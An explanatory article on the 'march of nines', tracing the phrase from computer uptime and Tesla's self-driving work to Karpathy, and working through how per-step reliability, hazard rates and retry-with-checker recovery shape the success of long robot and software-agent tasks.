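# The march of nines: from a 90 percent success rate to reliability good enough to deploy

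## What the nines are and where the argument comes from

Engineers often write high reliability as a row of nines, such as 90 percent, 99 percent and 99.9 percent. The march of nines is the argument that each further nine takes about as much effort as the one before, so a machine that succeeds nine times in ten has come only a small part of the way to being useful. Developers of self-driving cars made the phrase familiar by using it to explain why cars that drove faultlessly in demonstrations needed so many more years to become a product. It now also comes up in discussions of robots that can fold a shirt or pick a part out of a bin on most tries, and of how far they are from being reliable enough for a customer.

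### Counting nines

The success rate per attempt is the share of tries at a task that succeed, and the failure rate is the share that fail. A robot that picks up a cup in 900 of 1,000 tries has a success rate of 90 percent and a failure rate of 10 percent. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. A machine that always fails has no nines, a machine with a 10 percent failure rate has one, and a machine with a 1 percent failure rate has two. The number of nines is −log10 of the failure rate.

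| Success rate | Nines | Failures per 1,000 attempts | One failure in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100 | 10 attempts |
| 99% | 2 | 10 | 100 attempts |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1 | 1,000 attempts |
| 99.99% | 4 | 0.1 | 10,000 attempts |
| 99.999% | 5 | 0.01 | 100,000 attempts |

The success rates barely change after the second row, so they are a poor guide to improvement. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one percentage point, but it leaves people with a tenth as many failures to fix.

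The formula also gives fractions. A success rate of 95 percent is 1.3 nines, and 98 percent is 1.7. Halving the failure rate always adds 0.3 of a nine, whether the success rate rises from 90 to 95 percent or from 99.9 to 99.95. So a robot that has improved from 90 to 95 percent has covered more than half the distance to 99 in percentage points, but less than a third of it in nines.

### Nines per what?

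A count of nines means nothing without a unit, such as a mile or a trip. The writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The March of Nines*, puts human drivers at roughly one collision with an injury per million miles, which is six nines per mile. At that rate, about one ten-mile trip in 100,000 ends in an injury crash, or five nines per trip. Over a year of 10,000 miles, the chance of an injury crash is about one in a hundred, or two nines. Over sixty such years, it is about 45 percent, or a third of one nine. The driving is the same in each case, but as long as failures are rare, making the unit ten times longer removes one nine.

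The number of nines depends just as much on what counts as a failure. Kelly puts fatal crashes at about one per 100 million miles, so human drivers have six nines for injuries and eight for deaths. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, specified both the unit and the event in a tweet quoted in the title of CleanTechnica's *Tesla “trying to get probability of no injury above 99.999999% of miles*. His target for city driving was eight nines per mile without an injury, which would mean one hundredth as many injury crashes as Kelly's rough figure for human drivers.

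When a job has several steps, it can succeed less often than each step does. In a guest post for VentureBeat that applied the march of nines to office software, engineer Nikhil Mungel calculated the success rate of a ten-step job in which every step has to succeed. With 99.9 percent success at each step, the job succeeds 99 percent of the time, so three nines per step become two for the job. With 90 percent at each step, the job succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. A robot maker who reports "99.9 percent" could be measuring grasps, finished boxes or hours without help, so the same figure could describe very different machines.

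### From uptime to cars

People used nines to measure the uptime of computer services, the share of time a service is running, well before anyone applied them to cars. Meyer (2000) explained the usage in *availability and resiliency*, a message to a mailing list of network operators. Three nines meant less than 8.76 hours of outage a year, four nines less than 0.88 hours, and five nines less than 5.26 minutes. According to Meyer, getting a single machine beyond three nines could be a challenge, reaching four was extremely difficult without several machines to share the load, and reaching five was almost impossible for any single machine at an affordable price.

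Uptime is a share of time, while a robot's success rate is a share of attempts, so one can't be converted to the other without more information. Five minutes of outage a year could be one five-minute failure or three hundred one-second failures.

By then, computer companies were freely advertising five nines. USENIX's *ACME*, a slide from a 2002 conference on data storage, listed Cisco, HP, Microsoft and Sun among them, next to the telephone company AT&T. AT&T's switches had been down for less than two hours in 40 years, which is slightly better than five nines. But HP's guarantee applied only "in certain pre-defined, pre-tested customer environments", a condition similar to testing a robot only in the laboratory where it was trained.

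Kelly says that the phrase "march of nines" had been common in high technology for many years, and that makers of silicon wafers had long struggled to add nines to the purity of their crystals. Kelly gives no dates or documents for this, so the history before self-driving cars relies on Kelly's recollection alone.

In self-driving, the argument came before the phrase. In December 2015 a magazine profiled the hacker George Hotz, who had built a self-driving car more or less alone. Tesla responded with *Correction to article* (2015), which argued that getting a machine learning system to be 99 percent correct was relatively easy, but getting it to 99.9999 percent, where it ultimately needed to be, was "vastly more difficult". Tesla said a lone developer might manage a limited demonstration on a known stretch of road. It said it had built such a system two years earlier, and that the enormous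 expense lay in debugging it over millions of miles of widely differing roads. The company had an obvious interest in arguing that small competitors could not catch up, but all the later versions of the argument resemble this one.

The numbers were never precise. A few weeks later, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *machine learning limits* (2016), a post on a Utrecht University blog, quoted a report of a meeting between Musk and the bank Goldman Sachs. According to the report, Musk saw machine learning reaching 80 or 90 percent accuracy, while driving needed 99.999 percent. Within about two months, the easy part had dropped from two nines to one or less, and the target from six nines to five. The blogger found it "quite unclear what the numbers mean", a fair comment because neither figure had a unit.

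Musk was more specific on an earnings call in January 2019. According to the transcript, *TSLA Q4 2018 Earnings Call*, he said Tesla's cars recognized traffic lights about 98 percent of the time and needed to reach 99.999 percent. A driver who passes twenty lights a day would encounter a misread light every two or three days at the first rate and about every fourteen years at the second. Musk expected the system to be safe enough for full self-driving by about the end of 2019. The transcript also quotes him as wanting reliability to reach "several names", almost certainly a mishearing of "several nines".

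The full phrase was in use by that spring. In *Autonomy Investor Day*, a thread on the Tesla owners' forum Tesla Motors Club about the company's 22 April 2019 presentation to investors, one member asked how long "the march of 9s" would take once the car had all its features. Nobody asked what the phrase meant, so it was probably not new. The member who answered was hopeful that, although there might be millions of odd situations on the road, Tesla's large fleet would meet them sooner than anyone else's, and the march would not take "years and years".

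Musk's earliest datable use of the phrase "march of nines" is from 22 July 2020, in a call recorded in Rev's *Tesla (TSLA) Q2 2020 Earnings Call Transcript* (2020). Musk told investors he was very confident that the self-driving software would have all its functions by the end of the year. He said the real work would follow, "a long March of Nines" with a "massive amount of work" for each order of magnitude of reliability. Earlier uses may well exist, and it is unknown who first applied the phrase to cars.

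### Karpathy's version

The statement that most people now quote was made in October 2025 by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, when the phrase was in use there. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why it had taken a decade to get from impressive demonstrations to cars on the road. Karpathy objected that the job was nowhere near done and had started long before, since Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986. Karpathy then described a ride around Palo Alto, arranged by a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving project, in one of its early cars. The drive was perfect, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close, "and then it still took a long time".

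Karpathy dated the ride to "2014 or something like that" but also to when he joined Tesla, in 2017, so the year is uncertain. Either way, the mistake in judgment is easy to understand, because a car that fails on one trip in ten still gives nine visitors out of ten a perfect ride.

Karpathy's general lesson was that some products have a large gap between demo and product, and that the gap is widest where failure has serious consequences. Driving is the clear case. Karpathy said that much casual programming doesn't have this gap, but that software guarding millions of people's personal data does. Household robots presumably fall on both sides, since dropping a towel is harmless but dropping a kettle might do serious harm. The march of nines is the work of closing the gap, and "every single nine is the same amount of work." A demo that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, with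 the second, third, fourth and fifth still to come. Karpathy estimated that in about five years at Tesla, the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines".

That comes to between 20 and 30 months per nine. This is the closest the interview comes to a measurement, but it is a rough one. Karpathy gave no unit, no starting level and no definition of failure, and said of the count itself, "I don't know what it is." Musk's forecast of January 2019 implied much faster progress. Going from 98 to 99.999 percent on traffic lights in a year means gaining more than three nines, though on only one part of driving.

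In the same conversation, Patel suggested that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years (the two figures agree only for someone who drives 57,000 miles a year), and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. But a program that writes code all day, Patel added, produces seven years' worth of human output in far less time. At the same reliability per line of code, it therefore fails much more often per month than a human programmer would. Robots that work around the clock are in a similar position.

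Karpathy did not claim in the interview to have invented the phrase, which Musk and posters on the Tesla forum had used more than five years earlier. He contributed the flat statement that every nine takes the same amount of work, after years of doing that work himself.

### Three separate claims

The argument runs together three claims that can be true or false independently:

1. Long or continuous work needs many nines.
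2. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has reached only the first of them.
3. Each nine costs about the same amount of work.

If each nine takes the same amount of work, then after a demonstration that succeeds 90 percent of the time, three quarters of the work remains for a job that needs four nines. For a job that needs six nines, five sixths remains.

How many nines a job needs depends on whether success is measured per grasp, per shift or over some other unit, and on what happens after a failure. A robot that notices when it drops a part and picks it up again can get through a shift with a success rate per grasp that would be far too low if every drop stopped the line.

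The claim about demonstrations is partly true by definition, since 90 percent is one nine, but a given demonstration may not represent a 90 percent success rate. A film of one successful attempt could come from a system with almost any success rate above zero. Karpathy, who said he was "very unimpressed by demos", thought worst of those prepared specially to show and a little better of those a visitor can interact with.

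The claim that each nine takes equal effort is the boldest of the three, and early versions of the argument did not include it. Tesla in 2015 called the later nines vastly more difficult, and Musk in 2020 spoke of massive work for each, but neither quantified how the effort changes from one nine to the next. Kelly, in The Technium, reports equal effort as workplace folklore, alongside a harsher version in which each nine takes ten times the effort of the last. The assumption determines how much of the total work a 90 percent demonstration represents. If four nines are needed, the demonstration is less than a thousandth of the work when each nine takes ten times the effort of the last, and more than half when each takes half the effort.

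The first nine may not belong in the series, because it includes inventing the machine. By Karpathy's dates, nearly three decades separate the Carnegie Mellon truck from the perfect ride in Palo Alto, and the two or three nines at Tesla then took five years. Years are a bad measure of work, because a few university researchers get less done in a year than a large company does. But if the first nine took more work than each later one, a robot that has reached 90 percent is more than a quarter of the way to four nines, even if the later nines all take equal work.

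## How success compounds over a long task

A robot that clears a table has to do many things in a row, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the job. Each step in a long task therefore has to be much more reliable than each step in a short one. The required reliability is easy to calculate if every step is equally hard and failures are independent. Neither condition holds for real robots in real homes, and this matters most at the high success rates that customers want.

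### The product rule

Suppose the table holds two plates, two bowls and two glasses. The robot drives up to the table, grasps each of the six items, carries it to the dishwasher and sets it in the rack. Then it wipes the table. That makes 20 steps: one for the approach, three for each item and one for the wiping.

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p. The robot completes the first step on a share p of its attempts, and on a share p of those it also completes the second. By the product rule, it completes two steps on p × p of all attempts and n steps on pⁿ. Clearing the table takes 20 steps, so at 90 percent per step the robot succeeds on 0.9²⁰ of its attempts, or 12 percent. At 99 percent per step it succeeds on 82 percent of attempts, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds on 98 percent.

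| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

A task ten times as long needs one more nine of reliability per step to succeed about as often. A robot has about a 35 percent chance of completing 10 steps without a failure if each step succeeds 90 percent of the time. The chance is about 37 percent for 100 steps at 99 percent each, or 1,000 steps at 99.9 percent each. The expected number of failures is one in all three cases.

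A developer usually has to work backwards from the success rate a customer wants. If the whole task must succeed with probability P, each of its n steps must succeed with probability P^(1/n). For 90 percent success over 100 steps, each step needs 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9 percent. If clearing a table takes 20 steps, 90 percent success requires about 99.5 percent per step, and 99 percent success requires about 99.95 percent. When failures are rare, the failure rate allowed per step is roughly the acceptable failure rate for the whole task divided by the number of steps. A 10 percent failure rate over 100 steps allows about 0.1 percent per step.

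The rule also gives the 50% horizon, the number of steps at which the robot completes the task half the time. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p. For p close to 1, ln p is almost exactly −(1 − p), and ln 0.5 is −0.69, so n ≈ 0.69/(1 − p). The horizon is about seven steps for a robot with 90 percent success per step, 69 steps at 99 percent, and 693 at 99.9 percent. Halving the failure rate per step doubles the horizon.

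### Steps that differ

The product rule always gives the exact success rate of the whole task if each step's rate counts only the attempts in which all the earlier steps succeeded. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) reports rates of this kind for a two-armed surgical robot that handles a needle. The robot picked up the needle in 90 percent of the attempts in which it reached the needle, and regrasped it in 66.7 percent of the attempts in which it picked it up. The product is 60 percent, which is also the reported success rate for the whole task, so the reaching step must have worked every time.

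Replacing all these rates with one average is simpler, but it overstates the success rate for the whole task whenever the steps differ. Suppose a robot clearing a table never fails at 19 of the 20 steps but drops the last glass half the time. Its average success rate per step is 97.5 percent, and putting that into the product rule gives 60 percent for the whole table, while the true figure is 50 percent.

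An unreliable step lowers a task's success rate most when the task repeats it. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) estimates a 34 percent success rate for a robot job that includes inserting two strawberries. The robot gets up to three tries at each strawberry, and each try has a 30 percent chance of success. With six strawberries and the same odds at every step, the success rate for the whole job drops to about 6 percent.

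### Homes that differ

Unevenness between homes has the opposite effect. Suppose a robot never fails in half of all homes but succeeds at 80 percent of its steps in the other half, perhaps because those kitchens are dark and cluttered. Its average is 90 percent per step, for which the product rule gives 35 percent over ten steps. But the robot completes every ten-step task in the easy homes and 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent, of them in the hard ones, so its average over all homes is 55 percent. Over 100 steps, the average is 50 percent, while the product rule gives 0.003 percent.

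The extra success doesn't help a buyer with a dark kitchen, where the success rate is 11 percent. The developer should also shift effort to the hard homes, because in this example improving the easy ones can't raise the average, and every further nine has to come from the hard ones.

The same example shows how pooled data can mislead. The hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, stays constant in each home. Pooled over all homes, it falls from 10 percent at the first step to about 2 percent at the eleventh, because by then most of the runs in hard homes have failed and about 90 percent of the surviving runs are in easy homes. An engineer who saw only the pooled counts would wrongly conclude that the robot becomes more reliable as it works.

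Shared causes of failure work in a similar way. If a smeared lens ruins every step on one day in ten, and nothing fails on the other nine, the success rate is 90 percent both for a single step and for a whole day's work, however many steps the day contains.

Repeated runs of the same task show how failures can cluster. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues ran AI programs three times on each of a set of ordinary desktop computer tasks. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, succeeded on 57.6 percent of single runs. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, it would have succeeded on all three runs for 19 percent of the tasks. It did so for 45.4 percent, so most of the failures were evidently concentrated in particular tasks. The same arithmetic applies to three steps of a longer task.

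Vague instructions were a shared cause of some of those failures. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to make clear what counted as success, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed three times out of three rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent. A vague instruction is the same on every run, so a program that misreads it once will probably misread it again.

### Errors that build up

So far we have assumed that each step's chance of success doesn't depend on how well the robot did the earlier ones. In practice, a robot can complete a step but leave a plate tilted in the gripper or its base ten centimeters too far from the counter, so the next step starts from a worse position.

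Suppose the first of 20 steps fails 0.1 percent of the time, the second 0.2 percent, and so on up to 2 percent for the last. If every step were as reliable as the first, the task would succeed 98 percent of the time, but the actual rate is 81 percent. If the failure rate keeps rising at the same pace, a 40-step task succeeds only 44 percent of the time. With a constant failure rate per step, a success rate of 81 percent over 20 steps would fall only to 66 percent over 40.

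Robots that learn by imitation are especially prone to compounding errors. Their training data mostly shows people doing the task well, so it contains few examples of how to recover from a bad position. A small error takes the robot to a state it has rarely seen, where it makes a larger error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of the problem to the introduction of imitation learning in 1988.

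The problem is worse for continuous movements than for choices from a fixed list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a learner's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable and small disturbances die out on their own. The instability arises because the learner copies the demonstrator imperfectly and then has to act in the situations its own actions create. Error here means the gap between the robot's performance and the demonstrator's, so the result does not give a hazard rate. The growth is also not inevitable, since the same paper finds that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of situations prevent it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* studies two practical remedies: committing to several movements at a time and collecting demonstrations that deliberately stray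 from the ideal path.

One bad grasp can make a later step impossible and so fail the whole task. In *ManiSkillFormer*, Yu, Dabhi and colleagues (2026) gave a two-armed robot an 11-step job of putting toy bricks into a cup and a bowl, pouring the cup into a box and then placing the bowl in the box. The robot has to hold the cup by its sides to pour, because it can't turn the cup while gripping the rim. The full system planned each grasp to allow for the next movement and completed the job in five of ten trials, while a version that planned each movement separately completed it once.

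Yet the two versions tied, at six out of ten, on a job of picking up and placing six objects in turn, where how the robot held one object had no effect on the next. With ten trials each, the exact figures mean little, but the contrast fits the explanation. A test of grasping alone would have counted the grasp that ruined the pouring as a success. This is why Agia's (2026) Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, treats chaining robot skills as choosing each action to maximize the chance that the entire sequence succeeds.

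### Half-lives of software agents

The best measurements of how success varies with task length come from software agents, AI programs that carry out computer tasks by taking a series of actions on their own. METR, a research non-profit, collected 170 tasks, mainly in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and measured each task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR fitted a curve of success rate against task length for each agent and used it to find the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

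Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler account of the same data. Each agent may have a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. Success then decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour ones.

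Under this account, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this close enough to the prediction, given the noise. The half-life curve fitted the agents about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number for each agent instead of two.

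A constant hazard fitted people less well. Human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate should have fallen to 6 percent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the pattern might come from averaging over testers of different ability.

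In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes that lets the hazard change over time. The success rate at length t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where λ is the scale and k is the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model. Ord changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He put k at about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. The newer models had lower hazards than the older ones at every point, but about the same k.

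If two agents have the same 50% horizon but one has a falling hazard, with its failures concentrated near the start, that agent will fail more often on short tasks and less often on long ones.

The 99% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. Under a constant hazard, it is ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about 1/69, of the 50% horizon. Under a Weibull curve with shape k, the fraction is (1/69)^(1/k), or about 1/1,160 for k = 0.6. METR's log-logistic curve gives a fraction between these two. Its slope varies between models, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average at roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or 1.8. (The similarity to the Weibull shape value is a coincidence.) Reducing the odds of failure from even to 1 to 99 then takes 7.7 halvings of task length, which makes the 99% horizon about 1/200 of the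 50% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1/3 | 1/69 | 1/690 | 52 seconds |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 1/5 | 1/200 | 1/2,900 | 18 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1/7 | 1/1,160 | 1/54,000 | 3 seconds |

*Horizons in the first three columns of figures are fractions of the 50% horizon.*

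The three curves nearly agree at 80 percent, where METR has plenty of data, and spread apart at 99 percent, where it has little. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also found agreement in the middle of the range when it compared an exponential curve with METR's on a collection of mathematical programming problems. Both curves ranked the models the same way and gave 50 percent horizons of the same order of magnitude.

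Ord puts the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the log-logistic estimate, a wider gap than the ratio of about one sixth from the typical values in the table. The size of the gap therefore depends on which fits are compared. The log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull more plausible before considering the data. He concludes that 99% horizons, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

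Neither curve is very reliable when extrapolated that far. With the human shape of 0.37, the 99% horizon is about 1/93,000 of the 50% horizon. For people with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the 99% horizon would be 0.06 seconds, which is absurd. The fit describes how people do on tasks of minutes and hours, and isn't reliable for much shorter ones.

The choice of curve also affects how long each nine takes. METR found that 50% horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If the whole curve stretches at that rate and the hazard is constant, as in Ord's original model, the success rate on a task of fixed length gains a nine about every two years. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, each nine takes more than three years. In both cases the nines arrive at even intervals, as in the march of nines, but the length of the interval depends on the shape parameter, which nobody has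 measured well.

### Does the hazard really fall?

Hamilton's result may instead come from mixing tasks of different difficulty, which is also why the robot in easy and hard homes seemed to become steadier. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the pooled curve will show a falling hazard even when the hazard within each task is constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

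Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no Weibull or log-logistic horizon curve can establish how the hazard changes within a task. If the pooled data have a Weibull shape of 0.6, the shape within tasks could be 0.6, 1 or 2, depending on the mix of easy and hard tasks. The pooled shape is only a lower bound on the shape within tasks. In one of Zhao's simulations, the hazard within every task was constant (a shape of 1), but the usual fit gave a shape of 0.53.

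There is good evidence that METR's tasks vary in difficulty even when they are similar in length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at sets of repeated runs by one AI on the same task. In 83 percent of these sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would have been about 60 percent if the runs were independent and the success rate depended only on the AI and the length of the task.

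Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty in another way. The two statisticians found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Jonas Moss, whose analysis Zhao summarizes, found that allowing for uneven difficulty changes even the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

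Repeated runs can distinguish between the two explanations because the task stays the same. If the hazard is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task. If the hazard falls with time, the two-hour success is more likely, because the agent goes through the riskier early stage only once, and if the hazard rises, the two one-hour successes are more likely.

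If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon for four successful runs in a row should be one quarter as long as for a single run. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that found the horizon was a little over two fifths as long, averaged across models. A rising hazard would shift the ratio in that direction. In Zhao's own tests on two releases of METR's data, the evidence didn't clearly favor a falling hazard for any model. For all five leading models in the earlier release, pairs of runs started at different times pointed to a rising hazard.

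The evidence from the later release is less clear. Results for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way again showed signs of a rising hazard. But when Zhao kept only tasks whose lengths came from timing people rather than from estimates, none of ten leading models showed a clear rise. The tests also assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data cannot confirm. A rising hazard could mean that mistakes build up during a task, or that long tasks are harder for AI than their human time suggests.

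So Ord's statement that hazards decline as a task continues is stronger than the evidence supports. The pooled curve still describes the overall failure rate a company will see when it gives an agent a mix of short jobs, whatever causes the failures. But the remedy depends on the cause. If a few short jobs always fail and the rest never do, the company can find the bad ones and give them to people, which it can't do if any job can fail in its first minutes.

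### What carries over to robots

The arithmetic also applies to robots, because it doesn't depend on what the steps are. The warning about pooled data applies too, probably with more force, because two kitchens differ in more ways than two copies of the same software. A robot maker who averages over kitchens will see the same illusion of a falling hazard. The estimated shapes, however, don't transfer to robots. There is no reason to expect 0.6 for a robot arm, and minutes of human working time are a poor unit of task length when folding a towel may be harder for a robot than assembling a gearbox.

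Physical work also differs in ways that could make the hazard rise faster. A robot has to choose exact positions and forces, which is a harder case in the theory of imitation than a language model's choice from a fixed list of symbols. A robot also cannot undo some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, whereas a software agent can often restore an earlier version of a file. Many robot mistakes are easy to fix, though, and the product rule ignores recovery. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) calculates how much retrying each step can raise the success curve when the robot can usually tell that it has failed.

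Robotics has no data as extensive as METR's. The closest test of the product rule is in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used simulated kitchens. The researchers trained a robot foundation model that succeeded at 80 percent of single actions, such as opening a drawer, then gave it 20 household tasks, each requiring two to 15 such actions in different parts of the kitchen. A planning program chose each action. The researchers ran each task five times and compared the results with the product rule's prediction for 80 percent success per action.

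| Length of task | Product rule | First system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 actions (13 tasks) | 50% | 23% | 54% |
| 5–15 actions (7 tasks) | 25% | 11% | 34% |
| All 20 tasks | 41% | 19% | 47% |

The first system did less than half as well as the product rule predicted, mainly because the test of single actions left out planning and driving, which are also steps. Of the 81 failed runs, 17 went wrong in planning, such as choosing the wrong object; 21 in driving to a place where the arm could do the task; and 43 in handling objects.

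The improved system used the same model for the actions but added reminders of what the robot had already done, a check that the target was within reach, and small corrections to the gripper's position. It did slightly better than the product rule predicted. The rule could still hold for this system, because the corrections also raised the success rate of single actions above the 80 percent used in the formula, and the system could retry.

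The figures also allow a rough test of whether the hazard, the chance of failure at each action, is constant. The first system's result on short tasks implies a success rate of about 62 percent per action, but its result on long tasks implies about 70 percent. For the improved system, the rates are about 82 percent on short tasks and 84 or 85 percent on long ones. Both systems' success rates therefore fell less with task length than a constant hazard implies, as would happen if the tasks varied in difficulty.

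Success varied even between tasks with the same number of actions. With the improved system, the robot garnished a pancake in four of five runs but delivered a straw in only one, though both tasks have four actions. In two tasks with six actions each, it steamed food in a microwave in three of five runs but never heated a kebab sandwich. But the group of long tasks had only 35 runs per system, and the first system succeeded in just four, so chance could account for the whole difference.

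In tests by Yu and colleagues, a real robot picked up and placed one object successfully in 89 percent of 136 trials. For six objects in a row, the product rule predicts 50 percent success, and the robot succeeded in six of ten trials. For the 11-step job with the cup and the bowl, they also plotted the share of trials still succeeding after each step. This curve directly shows how success falls with task length, but with only ten trials, each failure lowers it by ten points. Half the trials succeeded through the last step, an average success rate of about 94 percent per step. For the versions of the system that did not plan ahead, the curve drops sharply at the pouring steps, so a constant failure rate per step would describe them poorly.

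Other tests give even less detail. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), one system scored about 76 percent on short tasks and 52 percent on long ones, which gives only two points on the curve of success rate against task length. CALVIN, a widely used robot benchmark, does record where each run first fails. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the robot receives a chain of instructions and is scored on the average number it completes before its first error. That average doesn't show the shape of the curve. On a chain of five instructions, a robot with a steady 90 percent success rate on each instruction would score 3.7, and so would a robot that completed all five on 74 percent of runs and failed at the first instruction on the rest. Over 20 instructions, the first robot would complete the whole chain on 12 percent of runs, while the second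 might still do so on 74 percent.

Zhao recommends testing software agents on the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. The same experiment would suit robots well. A table-clearing robot could be tested with two items on the table, then four, then eight, using the same kitchen and crockery each time. If the success rate with four items is the square of the rate with two, and the rate with eight is the fourth power of the rate with two, the hazard is constant, and the product rule can safely predict the success rate with twelve.

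## How noticing and retrying change the arithmetic

Under the product rule, one failed step ends the task. But a robot that tries to grasp a bowl and misses can often see that its gripper is empty and try again. This ability to notice and correct its own failures without human help is called recovery. It can greatly raise the success rate of a long task even if no single movement becomes more reliable.

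### One chance to recover

Suppose a step succeeds on the first try with probability p. If it fails, the robot notices with probability d, and its one recovery attempt then works with probability r. The step can succeed at once, or it can fail, be noticed and be repaired, so its success rate becomes

p′ = p + (1 − p)dr

If p, d and r are all 0.9, p′ is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 98.1 percent. The 20-step job of clearing the table then succeeds 68 percent of the time instead of 12 percent.

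The failure rate after recovery is (1 − p)(1 − dr), so recovery multiplies the failure rate by 1 − dr, however reliable the step was originally. In the example, recovery leaves 19 percent of the failures, which adds 0.7 of a nine. Adding a whole nine requires dr = 0.9, which means noticing and repairing must each succeed about 95 percent of the time. If the robot notices only half its failures, it gains a quarter of a nine and clears the table 32 percent of the time.

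Allowing more recovery attempts adds little in this example. If the robot can try again whenever it notices a failure, the step's success rate rises from 98.1 to 98.9 percent. All the remaining failures are ones the robot didn't notice.

### The detect-and-retry model

A robot can also make the opposite mistake and judge a successful action to be a failure. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* models both errors. It also describes Thea, a software layer in which a language model picks the robot's next action and a separate checker decides whether the action worked.

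The model's three inputs are the success rate p of each attempt, the checker's accuracy α, and the maximum number of attempts k. Each attempt ends in one of four ways.

| Attempt | Checker's verdict | Probability | With p = 0.85, α = 0.9 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Success | pα | 76.5% | The robot goes on to the next step |
| Succeeds | Failure | p(1 − α) | 8.5% | The robot retries needlessly |
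| Fails | Failure | (1 − p)α | 13.5% | The robot retries |
| Fails | Success | (1 − p)(1 − α) | 1.5% | The robot goes on with the step undone |

The two "failure" verdicts lead to a retry, so the chance of a retry after any attempt is q = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α. For the step to succeed on attempt j, the robot must have retried after all j − 1 earlier attempts, which has probability q^(j−1). Attempt j must then succeed and pass the check, which has probability pα. Adding up the k possible attempts gives

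p* = pα(1 + q + … + q^(k−1)) = pα(1 − qᵏ)/(1 − q)

The algebra is correct. With a perfect checker, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. With a checker that guesses at random, it gives p(1 − 2⁻ᵏ), which is worse than not checking. k includes the first try, so k = 5 means four retries. If the checker wrongly rejects a success on the last attempt, the step counts as failed.

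The robot stops only when the checker approves, so with unlimited attempts p* approaches the share of approved attempts that succeeded, which is pα/[pα + (1 − p)(1 − α)].

The example in the technical report uses a per-step success rate of p = 0.85 and allows up to five attempts. Without retries, a 20-step task at that rate succeeds 4 percent of the time.

| Checker's accuracy | One step, up to 5 attempts | One step, unlimited attempts | 20 steps, up to 5 attempts each |
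|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 40% |
| 90% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 67% |
| 95% | 99.06% | 99.08% | 83% |
| 99% | 99.81% | 99.82% | 96% |
| 100% | 99.99% | 100% | 99.8% |

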